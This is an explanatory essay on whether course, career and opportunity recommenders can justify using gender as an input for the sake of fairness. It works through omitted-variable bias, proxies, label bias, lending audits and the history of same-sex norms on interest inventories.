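# Using gender as an input to course and opportunity recommenders: can it be justified as a fairness correction?

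## How a recommender can use gender, and what a fairness correction could mean

A course recommender is software that scores the courses open to a student and shows the highest-scoring ones. Universities use recommenders to support human advisers, online platforms use them to sort catalogues of thousands of courses, and similar systems suggest careers, jobs and training. The scores come from a model, which is a formula fitted to the records of past students. The model's inputs about a person are called features, and gender can be one of them.

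People disagree about whether a recommender should use gender. Gender is a protected attribute, which means the law restricts treating people differently because of it. Critics regard scoring students by gender as discrimination, while defenders regard it as a way to correct an unfairness that would otherwise remain. "Using gender" and "correcting unfairness" can each mean several different things, and an argument that works for one meaning often fails for another.

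### From student records to a ranked list

The University of Birjand in Iran runs a fairly typical system on its student portal. Saadatfar, Hedayati-Nasab and colleagues built it from 416,558 records, each covering one student in one course (*A Hybrid AI Framework for Academic Advising*, 2026). The final grade is the label, the outcome the models learn to predict. The features include the student's grade average so far, past grades in courses of the same type, the instructor's grading history and the student's gender. The system sorts the records into ten clusters of similar cases and fits three prediction models in each. It averages their results to predict a student's grade in a new course, with a typical error of about 2.35 points on Iran's 20-point scale. It then applies a set of rules to check which courses the student may take, and suggests those in which the student is likely to reach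 the desired grade.

This approach dates back to at least 2011, when Austin Peay State University in Tennessee introduced Degree Compass. The tool ranked courses by how far they would advance a student's degree and then by predicted grade. Its grade predictions at universities came within about 0.59 of a grade point on average, according to EDUCAUSE Review. EdSurge's *Are You Still There?* (2018) reports that students saw the results as Netflix-style star ratings. The comparison with films can mislead, and the University of Memphis' *For Students* page warns that the stars on its own tool indicate a student's chance of academic success, not how much the student will like the course.

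Other recommenders predict enrolment instead of grades. *Skill-based Explanations for Serendipitous Course Recommendation* (2025) describes neural networks that take the sequence of courses a student has enrolled in and predict suitable next courses. The choice between grades and enrolments matters a good deal for gender, because enrolments record who took a course and not how well they did. If few women have ever taken advanced programming, a model trained on enrolments will give women a low probability of taking it, however well they would do.

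*FaiREO* (Polyzou, Kalantzi and Karypis, 2021) treats a course recommendation as an opportunity because, although students are free to ignore it, it gives them a chance to consider a course they might not have looked at otherwise. In the paper's example, a system that rarely shows coding classes to women could deprive Anna, a computer science student, of the experience she needs for a software job. Students who follow a skewed list also produce skewed enrolment records, which the next model learns from. *Equality of Learning Opportunity via Individual Fairness in Personalized Recommendations* (Marras, Boratto and colleagues, 2021) likewise treats suggested courses as learning opportunities that affect a person's job prospects, though the study did not test its system on live learners. How much a recommendation changes what students do is a separate empirical question.

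Most anti-discrimination statutes use the term "sex". Datasets use either "sex" or "gender", and most allow only two values. The Birjand records have a "Gender" column coded 1 and 2, while the student-performance data in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) have "sex", coded 0 for female and 1 for male. Here, "gender" means the category in a person's record, "women" and "men" mean people recorded as such, and "sex" appears where a law or dataset uses it. Students who fit neither category are mostly missing from the evidence.

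### Four points at which gender can enter

The most direct way to use gender is as a feature at scoring time. A model that does this is called aware. Birjand's model is aware, so changing only a student's gender code from 1 to 2 could change the predicted grade. A blind model does not use the protected attribute in training or scoring.

Designers can also use gender only in training. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines methods that use the protected attribute during training but produce a model that does not take it as input. Much of their appeal is legal. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating a person less favourably because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which is a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others. Training-only methods try to reduce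 disparate impact without disparate treatment.

Islam, Keya and colleagues (2021), in *Debiasing Career Recommendations with Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering*, show how this can work for careers and college majors. Their system turns each user's "likes" or film ratings into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the user's tastes. They average the women's vectors and the men's vectors separately, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one, which gives a direction v along which the two groups differ. The system then replaces each user's vector p with p − (p · v)v, which removes the part of p that lies along v. A later stage of training adds a penalty when the model recommends a career or major to women and men at different rates. The system applies the same formula to everyone, so it doesn't need to ask a new user's gender.

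An adjustment after scoring changes the output of a model that may not itself use gender. The simplest version sets a separate cut-off for each group, which, as *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) points out, requires the protected attribute at the moment of decision. Group norming is similar, but scores each person relative to others of the same group. Polyzou and colleagues start from each student's highest-scoring courses and then alter the lists step by step until each group's share of a course's recommendations is close to a target. The default target is the group's share of the student body. In a department of 100 men and 80 women, a course that the system recommends to 45 students would go to 25 men and 20 women. They also try to keep the total score of each group's recommendations near its original level, and the two goals often conflict. For the student, recommendations adjusted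 in this way depend on gender just as much as they would if gender were an input to the model. Some re-ranking methods don't use gender. Marras and colleagues reorder lists to even out properties such as the quality and affordability of the courses each learner sees, aiming for equality between individual learners.

Finally, an institution can keep gender out of the model and the lists and use it only in audits. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, explain that a model's high overall accuracy can hide much lower accuracy for a group that is underrepresented in the data. They cite work on dropout prediction in which training data with too many men led to less accurate predictions for women. Auditing for this requires gender data. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, note that evaluators without such data must infer people's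 groups from other data, which introduces some error. A university that refuses on principle to record gender therefore gives up the most reliable way to check whether its recommender treats women and men alike.

### Three aims that share a name

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague has a model that seldom rates women as suitable job candidates. He collects more records of women too, but nothing changes. Both engineers would have said they were correcting bias, but more data didn't help the second model because the problem was in the human ratings it learned from.

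A fairness correction can mean repairing a wrong prediction. Suresh and Guttag use the term aggregation bias for the error that arises when one formula is applied to groups in which the same inputs go with different outcomes. In their medical example, blood-sugar readings relate to diabetes differently across ethnic groups and genders, so a single model may not suit any group. At a university, women with a B in school mathematics might go on to earn better grades in statistics than men with a B. A single formula would then underrate the women and overrate the men. A model that doesn't use gender cannot correct this unless other features stand in for gender. Depending on the error, the correction can raise or lower a group's scores, and a model of job-seekers' prospects in Austria lowered women's scores.

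A correction can also be meant to offset bias in the labels, the recorded outcomes a model learns from. Kizilcec and Lee give the example of college grade averages, which may understate what disadvantaged students have achieved because of biased graders, unequal access to learning resources, or stereotype threat (the pressure of being judged through a negative stereotype, which can depress performance). In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure such bias as the share f of a group's true successes that are recorded as failures. If f is 0.2 for women, one in five successful women is recorded as unsuccessful. They injected errors of this kind into training data on income, credit, crime, employment and medical images, then tested the models against the original labels. Biased labels combined with features that reveal group membership could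 do far more harm than a shortage of data about the group. None of their datasets concerned courses, but the mechanism does not depend on the setting. If the record is wrong about women, the previous aim of matching it more closely for them makes the model worse, and adding gender as a feature may help the model learn the error.

The third possible aim is to compensate for earlier disadvantage. Suppose a recommender uses accurate records and correctly predicts that a woman whose school steered her away from computing will probably get a lower grade in advanced programming than a man who has been coding since he was twelve. Someone may still hold that the university should show her the course. Suresh and Guttag call the underlying problem historical bias and illustrate it with image search. In 2018, 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women. Collecting more data would not settle whether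 a search for "CEO" should return pictures in that proportion, because that depends on what the system ought to do.

Whether a correction addresses a biased record or an earlier disadvantage can depend on what the record is supposed to measure. For example, Kizilcec and Lee list unequal access to learning resources among the reasons that grades mislead. The grade of a student who had no access is wrong if grades are supposed to measure talent, but accurate if they are supposed to measure what the student can do today, in which case the unfairness happened earlier. People who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about which correction they are making.

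### Measuring fairness between groups

Researchers compare groups with a few statistical measures. Kizilcec and Lee illustrate them with a model that flags students at risk of dropping out of a class of 100 men and 80 women. The same measures apply to a recommender if "flagged" is replaced with "recommended".

- Demographic parity requires equal rates of flagging: the model flags 30 of the 100 men and 24 of the 80 women, which is 30% of each.
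- Equal error rates require the model to be right and wrong equally often for each group, given what really happens: it flags 60% of the men and 60% of the women who later drop out, and 20% of the men and 20% of the women who stay.
- Calibration within groups requires a given score to mean the same average outcome in each group: the model flags 30 men and 35 women, and 18 of those men and 21 of those women drop out, which is 60% of each.

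Each of these criteria has a known weakness. Demographic parity ignores any difference between women's and men's actual dropout rates. Equal error rates usually require a different cut-off for each group, which means using gender after scoring. A calibrated model can still lead to an absurd policy. If 25% of men and 50% of women drop out, a model could flag every man, plus a few women of whom only a quarter will leave. A flag would then mean a 25% chance of dropping out for both groups, but most of the women who needed help would get none.

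The measures also differ in how much they depend on recorded outcomes. Equal error rates and calibration both compare predictions with those outcomes, so a model can pass either test perfectly even if the record is biased against women. Demographic parity does not use recorded outcomes, which appeals to people who distrust the record but not to those who think it is roughly right.

### Why deleting the gender column does not delete the information

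Removing gender from the data rarely avoids the dispute, because other features, called proxies, carry the same information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper about lending, repeats a distinction between simple proxies, where one feature is linked to the protected attribute, and complex proxies, where several features are linked to it together. A first name on a CV is a simple proxy for gender. So is a "like" for the Barbie page on Facebook, an example from Islam and colleagues. The "like" may be correlated with being female and with not studying computer science, so a career recommender could learn the link between the two without a gender column.

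Complex proxies are harder to spot. Hasan and Fritz (2022), in *Understanding Utility and Privacy of Demographic Data in Education Technology*, used Open University data on 32,593 students in 22 courses, including counts of each student's clicks in 20 categories, such as quizzes, forum discussions and visits to the course home page. None of these categories is obviously related to gender, yet Hasan and Fritz trained models that could infer a student's gender from this kind of behaviour. Experiments in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) also support the view that leaving out the protected attribute is not enough to make a model fair.

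Ceccon and colleagues measure the leak by training a second model to guess the protected attribute from the remaining features. They score its guesses by AUC, which for gender is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be a woman than a randomly chosen man. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the model rates every woman above every man. Sharma warns that an average like this can miss a feature that reveals little about most people but everything about a few. For example, membership of a women's engineering society is a poor guide to gender overall, because most women do not belong to one, but it reveals the gender of every student who does.

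This does not make a blind model equivalent to an aware one, because proxies are usually imperfect and a model uses them only as far as they help it predict the label. Depending on its other features, a blind recommender can contain anywhere from almost none to almost all of the information about gender.

### A running example

In a simple example, a university offers an advanced programming course graded from 0 to 4. Its recommender shows the course to students whose predicted grade is at least 3.0, a B. The model predicts this grade from the student's prior mathematics grade and, if the university decides to include it, gender. At every prior mathematics grade, there are as many women as men.

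In this set-up, a student's mathematics grade gives no information about gender, so a blind model cannot use it as a proxy. Any difference between the predictions for a woman and a man with the same mathematics grade must therefore come from the gender feature. The set-up does not specify what grades women and men with equal mathematics grades go on to receive in the programming course, or whether those grades fairly reflect what they learned.

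## The case for including gender: leaving it out misjudges people

Suppose women in the advanced programming course earn grades 0.4 higher, on average, than men with the same prior mathematics grade. A recommender that ignores gender will pass over some women who would have earned a B and show the course to some men who are likely to earn less than a B. People who defend using gender for the sake of accuracy think this is unfair to the women and doesn't help the men.

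The best-known statement of the position is about race. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that the many efforts to "blind" algorithms to race rest on a misleading intuition and may do harm. Their main claim is that "a preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator", meaning the procedure that turns past records into predictions. They argue that fairness can change how an institution uses the predictions, for example by giving each group its own cut-off, but shouldn't change which features are used to make them.

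Suppose a university wants more women in advanced programming than its grade predictions alone would bring in. Whether it invites ten extra women or fifty, it will want those most likely to do well, so it needs the most accurate ranking of women it can get. A university that wants no extra women needs the same ranking, and the only difference is how far down the list it goes.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, prove a general version of this. They imagine a planner who has a limited number of places to fill and gives each group's outcomes a weight, ψ. The planner does best by admitting everyone whose expected outcome is above τ/ψ, with τ set so that the places are exactly filled. If ψ is 1 for men and 1.1 for women, and the men's cut-off is a grade of 3.0, the women's cut-off is 3.0/1.1, or about 2.73. The weights change only the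 cut-offs. The planner always computes expected outcomes the same way, using every informative feature, including group membership.

### How a blind model gets both groups wrong

The size of the error in the programming course follows from a short calculation. Write the average grade of students with a given record as

grade = a + b × (prior grade) + c × (woman)

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The number c is the difference between women and men who have the same prior grade. In this example a is −0.2, b is 1 and c is 0.4.

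A blind model has to make the same prediction for everyone with the same prior grade, and the most accurate choice is the average of what those students go on to earn. If a share w of them are women, that average is a + b × (prior grade) + c × w. A woman's expected grade is a + b × (prior grade) + c, so the blind model under-predicts her grade by c × (1 − w), or c times the share of men, and over-predicts a man's by c × w. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

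Half the students at every prior grade are women, so the blind model's predictions are 0.2 too low for women and 0.2 too high for men. A woman with a prior grade of 2.9 can expect a 3.1 in the course, but the model predicts 2.9, and the recommender, with its cut-off of 3.0, does not show her the course. A man with a prior grade of 3.1 can expect a 2.9, but the model predicts 3.1, so the recommender shows him the course. With gender as a feature, the recommender shows the course to women with a prior grade of at least 2.8 and to men with at least 3.2, which reverses both decisions. The man might well object that he has the better mathematics grade. But on the accuracy argument, the mathematics grade matters only as a predictor of the programming grade, and the woman can expect a higher programming grade than he can.

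When the groups are unequal in size, the smaller one has the larger error. If only one student in five were a woman, the gender-blind model would under-predict women by 0.32 and over-predict men by 0.08. This weakens the argument that leaving gender out protects women in male-dominated subjects.

The usual checks can easily miss the problem. The errors for women and men cancel out across the class, so the average prediction is exactly right. Overall accuracy also hardly changes. If the aware model is typically wrong by 0.8 of a grade point, because students vary for many reasons, dropping gender raises the typical error only to about 0.82. The problem shows up when the university compares women and men with the same prediction. Among students with a blind prediction of 3.0, the women average 3.2 and the men 2.8, so the blind model is not calibrated within groups.

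The calculation so far assumes that prior grades are unrelated to gender. When they are related, the prior grade becomes a partial proxy for gender. The same formulas hold, but w becomes the share of women among students with a given prior grade. Suppose women are 30% of the students with a 2.5 in mathematics and 70% of those with a 3.5. The blind model then under-predicts women by 0.28 at the lower grade and 0.12 at the higher one, and over-predicts men by 0.12 at the lower grade and 0.28 at the higher one.

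Leaving gender out also distorts comparisons between students of the same gender. Two men with prior grades of 2.5 and 3.5 can expect results one grade point apart, but the blind model predicts a gap of 1.16 because it includes part of women's advantage in the second man's prediction. With many features, such distortions can put students of the same gender in the wrong order. But the blind model's error for each group shrinks as the features reveal more about gender. If they reveal it completely, a flexible enough blind model makes the same predictions as an aware one, so the argument for adding gender no longer holds and there is little point in leaving it out.

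### When the same record means different things

In the simple version of the programming course, the university doesn't need gender in the model. It could recommend the course to the same students by keeping the blind predictions and setting the cutoff at 2.8 for women and 3.2 for men.

Separate cut-offs are not enough when a feature predicts differently for women and men. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a firm that predicts future sales from its salespeople's past sales and their managers' ratings. The managers' ratings of men are informative, but they discriminate against women by giving them all the lowest rating. A model without gender as an input has to treat a low rating the same way for everyone, so it underestimates women's future sales. If gender is included, the model can learn from the sales records that ratings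 predict men's sales but not women's, and will then give the women's ratings no weight.

A lower cut-off for women could correct much of the harm in that example, because every woman has the same rating. Suppose instead that the managers rated women more or less at random. The blind model would still give weight to the ratings, so it would rank women who happened to get high ratings above more capable women, and lowering the cut-off would admit the wrong women.

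Kleinberg and his co-authors tested the argument on college admissions, with race as the protected attribute. They used data from the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988, which followed a national sample of American pupils from eighth grade into their mid-twenties. From the 4,274 white and 469 black students in their sample who had attended a four-year college, they predicted whether each student's college grade average would fall below 2.75, using school grades, test results and similar records. One model did not use race. A second adjusted the school records so that black and white students had the same averages, and a third included race as an input.

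They then simulated a college that admits the top half of the students. It ranks black and white students separately and admits the top-ranked black students until they make up a chosen share of the class. With the three models held to the same academic standard, where 14% of the admitted students would end up below 2.75, the class was 7% black with the blind model, 11% with the adjusted records and 19% with the aware model.

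Kleinberg and colleagues trace the difference to school records that predict college success differently for black and white students. The race-blind model rated some black students near the highest risk of low grades, while the race-aware model placed them in the lowest-risk tenth. A college that used the race-blind model would turn those students away and admit weaker black students instead.

The result supports their theory, but its direction is more informative than its exact size. Without survey weights, half the sample is about 2,370 students, and 19% of that is about 450, nearly every black student in the data. Weighting could change the count, but the 19% figure still seems to describe a more extreme policy than any college is likely to adopt.

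By contrast, a more recent admissions report by Sanchez (2025) for ACT, the organisation behind one of the main American admission tests, concludes that leaving race and ethnicity out of predictions of college success introduces no notable bias and may even make them fairer. Simple statistical models that used ACT scores also tended to do better on measures of fairness than a more complex machine-learning model designed to be fair. ACT has an interest in showing that its scores work well without information about race, but the finding is consistent with the theory. If c is close to zero and the features mean much the same thing in each group, a blind model loses very little.

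For gender, the closest parallel in education comes from research on admission tests and college grades. American researchers have long reported that women tend to earn somewhat higher college grades than men with the same test scores, which is the pattern assumed in the programming course. But it would be a mistake to apply a single figure from this research to a course recommender, which predicts grades one course at a time. Part of a gap in overall averages can arise because women and men choose courses with different grading standards. A university would have to estimate c for each course or group of courses, and c might be positive in one department and negative in another.

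### Evidence on gender from lending

The most detailed evidence about gender comes from consumer loans, where American law forbids lenders from using it. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans that a large online platform made in 2019. The platform's software approved and priced the loans without human involvement and without using gender or race.

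Their test compares profits. If a lender judges risk correctly and sets interest rates to match, loans to women and men should earn about the same return. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests women were paying too much for the risk they posed. The lender did aim for higher returns on riskier loans, but that can't explain the gap, because men were the riskier borrowers.

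Coots and colleagues did not have the platform's risk score, so they built a model from the same features, without gender. It predicted men's defaults accurately and slightly overestimated women's. The platform's prices showed a similar pattern, with women defaulting less often than men at any given interest rate. Adding gender to the model removed the error. Using that model would have raised women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points and lowered men's by 0.5. Men's average interest rate would have risen by 0.3 points, while women's would have hardly changed.

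By the usual measure, the two models were almost equally good at telling defaulters from non-defaulters, with an AUC of 0.665 for the blind model and 0.667 for the aware one. As in the programming course, a systematic error about a group can be too small to notice in overall accuracy and still change who gets a loan. A developer who looked only at AUC would miss this and conclude that gender and race were not worth including.

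The audit is limited as evidence about gender alone because the platform had inferred gender from first names and the aware model added gender and race together. The blind model also underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers, so the aware model would have cut their approval rate by 3 points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. More accurate predictions would therefore have helped women but hurt Black borrowers. Anyone who supports aware models because they help disadvantaged groups has to decide what to do when the models hurt such a group.

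A second lending study, *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022), used a large public data set from a global online lender to simulate three legal regimes. Under the first, a lender could collect gender and use it in its models. Under the second, it could collect gender but not use it as a feature, and under the third it could do neither. The regimes that banned the use of gender produced significantly more discrimination and slightly lower profits, according to Ovchinnikov's summary of the results, *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (2022). He recommends that the law allow lenders to collect and use gender responsibly.

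Both lending studies show that leaving out gender can work against women, so it is hard to defend the view that removing it is always the safe choice. They can't show how large the problem is in courses, which would require tests on student records. Loan repayment is also a more straightforward label than a grade, which depends partly on who is marking.

### A trustworthy grade and enough students

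The accuracy argument depends on trustworthy labels. Suppose women and men with the same mathematics grade write equally good programs, but graders mark the women 0.4 lower. In a class that is half women, a blind model would underestimate the quality of women's work by 0.2, while an aware model would learn the graders' full bias and underestimate that quality by 0.4.

Even the sales example is weaker than it looks. The firm uses its predictions to decide who gets the most lucrative clients. If managers have been steering those clients to men for years, women's sales records also reflect that discrimination, and a model that uses gender will predict from those records that women sell less.

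Rambachan and colleagues answer this by distinguishing between the outcome in the data and the outcome that matters. Their planner still starts with the most accurate prediction of the recorded outcome, then uses beliefs about how the two outcomes are related to convert it into a prediction of the one that matters. In the grading example, that means adding 0.4 to the women's predicted grades. The planner would discard the data only if the recorded outcome carried no information about the one that matters.

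This is mathematically sound, but a university can't work out from the grades alone how biased they are. The 0.4 has to come from other evidence, perhaps a study in which examiners mark the same work with and without names. Without such evidence, the university would be adjusting grades by a guess. If it suspects a bias against women but can't estimate it, I would not expect a model that uses gender and is trained on the raw grades to be fairer than one that leaves gender out.

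The records also have to represent the students who will get the recommendations. Rambachan and colleagues assume that the training data are a random sample of the population of interest, but course records rarely are, because they cover only students who took the course. If the few women who enrolled in advanced programming were unusually keen on it, their 0.4 advantage may come from that enthusiasm, and a typical woman with the same mathematics grade might have no advantage.

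Estimates of the gap between women and men are also unreliable in small courses. In a course with records for 10 women and 90 men, whose grades typically vary by 0.8 around what their mathematics grades would predict, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.27. If there were no real gap, roughly one such course in eight would still show a gap of 0.4 or more in either direction. With 100 women and 900 men, the standard error falls to about 0.08, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of 0.4. A university with hundreds of small courses would do better to pool similar ones, or to shrink each estimate towards zero, than to use every estimate unadjusted.

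### When a regulator might still ban the feature

So far we have assumed that whoever builds the model wants to treat women and men fairly. Rambachan and colleagues also consider firms that are prejudiced and give less weight to the successes of a disadvantaged group. Such a firm can use group membership to set a higher bar for that group. If a regulator bans the use of group membership in decisions, the firm then has a motive to add features that correlate with it. Allowing more features makes unprejudiced firms more accurate but also gives prejudiced firms more ways to screen people out.

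Audits solve this problem in their model. If firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can see which features really predict the outcome. The best policy is then to allow all of those features but ban group membership from the decision rule, which reduces discrimination to zero.

The economists who defend aware models also arrive at a ban because, in this part of the analysis only, they assume that the groups have the same average outcome once the relevant features are known. In the notation of the programming course, c is zero, so a ban doesn't reduce accuracy. When c is 0.4, a ban restrains prejudiced designers but also causes students to be misjudged, and their result doesn't show which effect matters more. Outright prejudice may be rare among people who build course recommenders, but they could have other conflicts of interest. For instance, a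 platform that earns money from each enrolment could use gender to show women whatever women tend to buy.

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) reach a more conditional answer in *Algorithm Design*. In their model, a regulator controls the inputs, and someone else who cares only about accuracy chooses the algorithm. They count an algorithm as fairer when its error rates for the two groups are closer together. The regulators they consider range from those who want as few errors as possible to those who care only about equal error rates.

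The answer depends on whether the other inputs are balanced, meaning that the rule that is best for women makes fewer errors about women than about men, and the rule that is best for men makes fewer errors about men than about women. Under a mild technical condition, banning gender as an input leaves every one of these regulators worse off if and only if the other inputs are strictly balanced. School records could easily be unbalanced. If most of the men took programming at school and few of the women did, the records might predict men's results better than women's under any rule, including the one that is best for women. Some regulators would then lose nothing by banning gender.

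The result also lets the regulator blur information about one group before it reaches the algorithm. Liang and colleagues give the example of a test that predicts success perfectly in one group but is right only 60% of the time in the other. Without the test, the algorithm can only guess, and it is wrong about half of each group. With the test, its error rates are 0% and 40%. A regulator who cares only about equality would rather ban the test, which leaves both groups at 50%. If the regulator can treat the groups differently, a better option is to add noise to the first group's results until both error rates are 40%. Both groups then get more accurate predictions than under the ban, but the first group has a 40% error rate when it could have had 0%.

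They apply the same reasoning to American college admissions after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard's use of race. A college that can consider race can also adjust how it uses test scores for each group, so it has no reason to discard them. If it cannot consider race and cares enough about equal error rates, it may do best to drop the scores altogether. Banning one feature can therefore create a reason to drop others, including some that help identify able students whose other records understate their ability.

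## The case for compensating: adjusting for biased records and unequal starts

Suppose the gap in the programming course is reversed, and women earn grades 0.4 lower, on average, than men with the same mathematics grade. A gender-aware model predicts lower grades for women, so the recommender shows the course to fewer of them. The accuracy argument supports this result, because women who take the course do get lower grades. People who want to compensate argue that the cause of the gap matters. The men may have learned to program in school clubs that discouraged girls, or the graders may mark women down. If so, an accurate prediction carries past unfairness into future recommendations, and on this view the university should use gender to offset the gap instead of reproducing it.

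The two arguments for collecting gender can therefore conflict. The accuracy argument holds only if grades can be trusted, but people who want to compensate think unfair treatment shaped the grades, and would rather score students by what they could have achieved if treated fairly.

Compensating does not always require using gender when scoring students. If the unfairness affected only the programming grades, the university can use gender in training to estimate the 0.4 gap, then leave the gap out when it scores students. Everyone with the same mathematics grade then gets the same prediction. But if girls were also discouraged in school mathematics, a given mathematics grade is a greater achievement for a woman than for a man, and the recommender needs gender as an input to adjust for this.

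### Comparing women with women

The idea is older than machine learning. A vocational interest inventory is a questionnaire that works as a simple career recommender. People mark whether they would like activities such as repairing a car or caring for small children, and the inventory totals their answers on several scales and suggests occupations that match the highest totals. *The Measurement of Vocational Interests* (Hansen, 1984) puts the use of one inventory, the Strong-Campbell, at more than a million a year.

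Women and men answer interest inventories differently. *Development and Validation of Sex-Balanced Interest Inventory Scales* (Hanson, Prediger and Schussel, 1977) reports that on about half the items in traditional inventories, the shares of women and men who answered "like" differed by more than 15 percentage points. The psychologist John Holland, whose Self-Directed Search sorted people into six types, reported raw totals without adjusting for this difference. His inventory referred many more men than women to scientific and technical work, and many more women than men to social service and the arts.

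Other inventories, including the Strong, used same-sex norms, a form of group norming. The scorer subtracts the average for the person's sex from the raw score and divides by the standard deviation for that sex. If women average 8 points on a mechanical scale and men average 16, with a standard deviation of 4 in each group, a woman with 14 points gets (14 − 8)/4 = 1.5, and a man with 14 gets (14 − 16)/4 = −0.5. Both expressed the same level of interest, but only the woman's report would suggest mechanical work.

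In *Sex-Role Socialization and Employment Realities*, Prediger and Cole (1975) defended comparing people's interest scores with those of their own sex. They argued that the encouragement girls and boys get to develop mechanical interests may differ as much as January weather in Mississippi and Minnesota, and nobody would compare raw "interest in snow" scores from those two states. A woman whose mechanical interest is high for a woman has developed it with little encouragement.

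The dispute was partly about what would happen as careers opened up to women. Raw totals make sense under what Prediger and Cole call the socialization dominance hypothesis, that people will be satisfied only in occupations that fit their upbringing, so change has to start with how children grow up. Same-sex norms make sense under the opportunity dominance hypothesis, that adults will find satisfaction in a wider range of work once it is open to them, whatever their upbringing.

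The choice of rule greatly affected which careers were suggested. With same-sex norms, similar proportions of women and men got their highest score in each field, so many more women received suggestions in science, business and the technical trades. Holland and his colleagues thought this unrealistic. They argued that inventories "simply tally the effects of one's life history and heredity", and that suggestions should resemble the jobs people actually hold. Among employed Americans with at least some college, 70% of women and 20% of men worked in the occupations Holland classed as Social. Holland's group thought an inventory that departed far from such figures would mislead women about their prospects. Prediger and Cole replied that by this standard an inventory from the 1850s should have suggested farming to nearly every man and homemaking to nearly every woman.

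### What should the score predict?

Holland had supporting evidence, since he and Gary Gottfredson had found that raw totals predicted college women's occupational preferences much better than normed scores did. Prediger (1976) reanalyzed their data in *Alternatives for Validating Interest Inventories Against Group Membership Criteria*, counting the correct predictions separately for each type of occupation.

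| Type of occupation preferred | Women in the sample | Correct with raw totals | Correct with same-sex norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 657 | 73% | 24% |
| Investigative (scientific) | 139 | 45% | 52% |
| Artistic | 117 | 49% | 46% |
| Enterprising (business) | 48 | 4% | 21% |
| Conventional (clerical) | 24 | 29% | 54% |

Raw totals correctly predicted the occupation type of 62% of the women overall, and normed scores 31%. If each occupation type counts equally, the figures are 40% and 39%. Prediger points out that predicting "Social" for every woman, without using the inventory, would have been right for 67% of them overall.

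He argued that the overall count is the right measure only for predicting which job a person will enter. A counsellor wants to know which jobs a person should consider, so the inventory should identify an engineer's interests as reliably as a social worker's, however few women become engineers. In a caste society, he wrote, the inventory that best predicted people's jobs would hardly ever suggest one outside their caste. Anyone who trains a course recommender on enrolments today faces the same choice between predicting what people will do and suggesting what they should consider.

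The argument is good, but the table also shows that the norms failed to suggest social occupations to three quarters of the women who wanted them. Equal weighting hides this because it counts 24 women in one row as much as 657 in another.

Later evidence was more favorable to same-sex norms. Hanson and colleagues describe a study that scored 1,073 community college students in 1970 and compared the results with their jobs or job plans in 1975. With each type counted equally, same-sex norms matched the outcome for 44% of women and 38% of men, compared with 36% and 33% for raw totals. In a second study, of 1,443 students' choice of major, the norms again did better than raw totals for women (39% against 33%) and about equally well for men. On this measure, comparing women with women did not make the suggestions less accurate. All three researchers worked for the American College Testing Program,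 which published a competing inventory, so they had a stake in the result.

They still wanted to replace same-sex norms. Some people thought it unfair to score women and men differently, counsellors found the statistics hard to explain, and clients who asked for their scores on the other sex's norms received two contradictory reports. So they changed the questions. They tried out more than 200 items on 10,211 people and kept 90 that women and men answered in similar ways, which brought the typical overlap between women's and men's scores to 92%. The new inventory could be scored without knowing anyone's sex. *Criterion-Related Validity of Sex-Restrictive and Unisex Interest Scales* found it about as valid as both older methods among roughly 1,600 high school seniors and 2,000 college seniors. A university can take the same approach only if it can choose what to ask its students, rather than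 working from existing transcripts.

Test publishers have never agreed on whether to score women and men separately. The occupational scales of the Strong Interest Inventory still give different results for women and men. Its publisher, The Myers-Briggs Company, advises clients who identify as neither to pick one as a starting point and then look at both reports. In *Sex and Gender in Test Development* (2025), another publisher, PAR, commits to combined-sex norms in its new tests, partly because separate norms for two sexes fit transgender and nonbinary people badly.

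### Ranking job seekers within their own group

The United States Employment Service applied group norming to race and ethnicity in the 1980s. It did not score women and men separately, but the case is relevant because the scores helped decide who got a chance at a job, not just which jobs a person might consider.

The service's General Aptitude Test Battery measured abilities such as verbal and numerical reasoning and manual dexterity. Local offices that adopted the new system converted each applicant's score into a percentile within one of three groups: black, Hispanic and everyone else. They referred applicants to employers from the highest percentile down. A black applicant who outscored 80% of black test-takers ranked equally with a white applicant who outscored 80% of the "other" group, even if the white applicant had the higher raw score. The service wanted to send employers the most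 able applicants without shutting out most black and Hispanic job seekers. Under this rule, the groups received referrals at similar rates.

A committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the practice in 1989 and supported adjusting the scores, because the test predicted everyone's performance rather poorly and the errors fell unevenly. The committee did not think the test underpredicted black workers' performance.

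As a simplified example, suppose two groups' average test scores differ by one standard deviation, and within each group scores have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance. If a given score predicts the same average performance in both groups, the groups' average performance differs by only 0.3 standard deviations. Yet among workers who perform equally well, average scores still differ between the groups by 1 − 0.3², or 0.91 standard deviations. A single cut-off therefore rejects a far larger share of the good workers in the lower-scoring group, even though the scores are calibrated. Ranking people by percentile within their own group removes that disadvantage, but at the same percentile, members of the lower-scoring group have expected performance 0.3 standard deviations lower.

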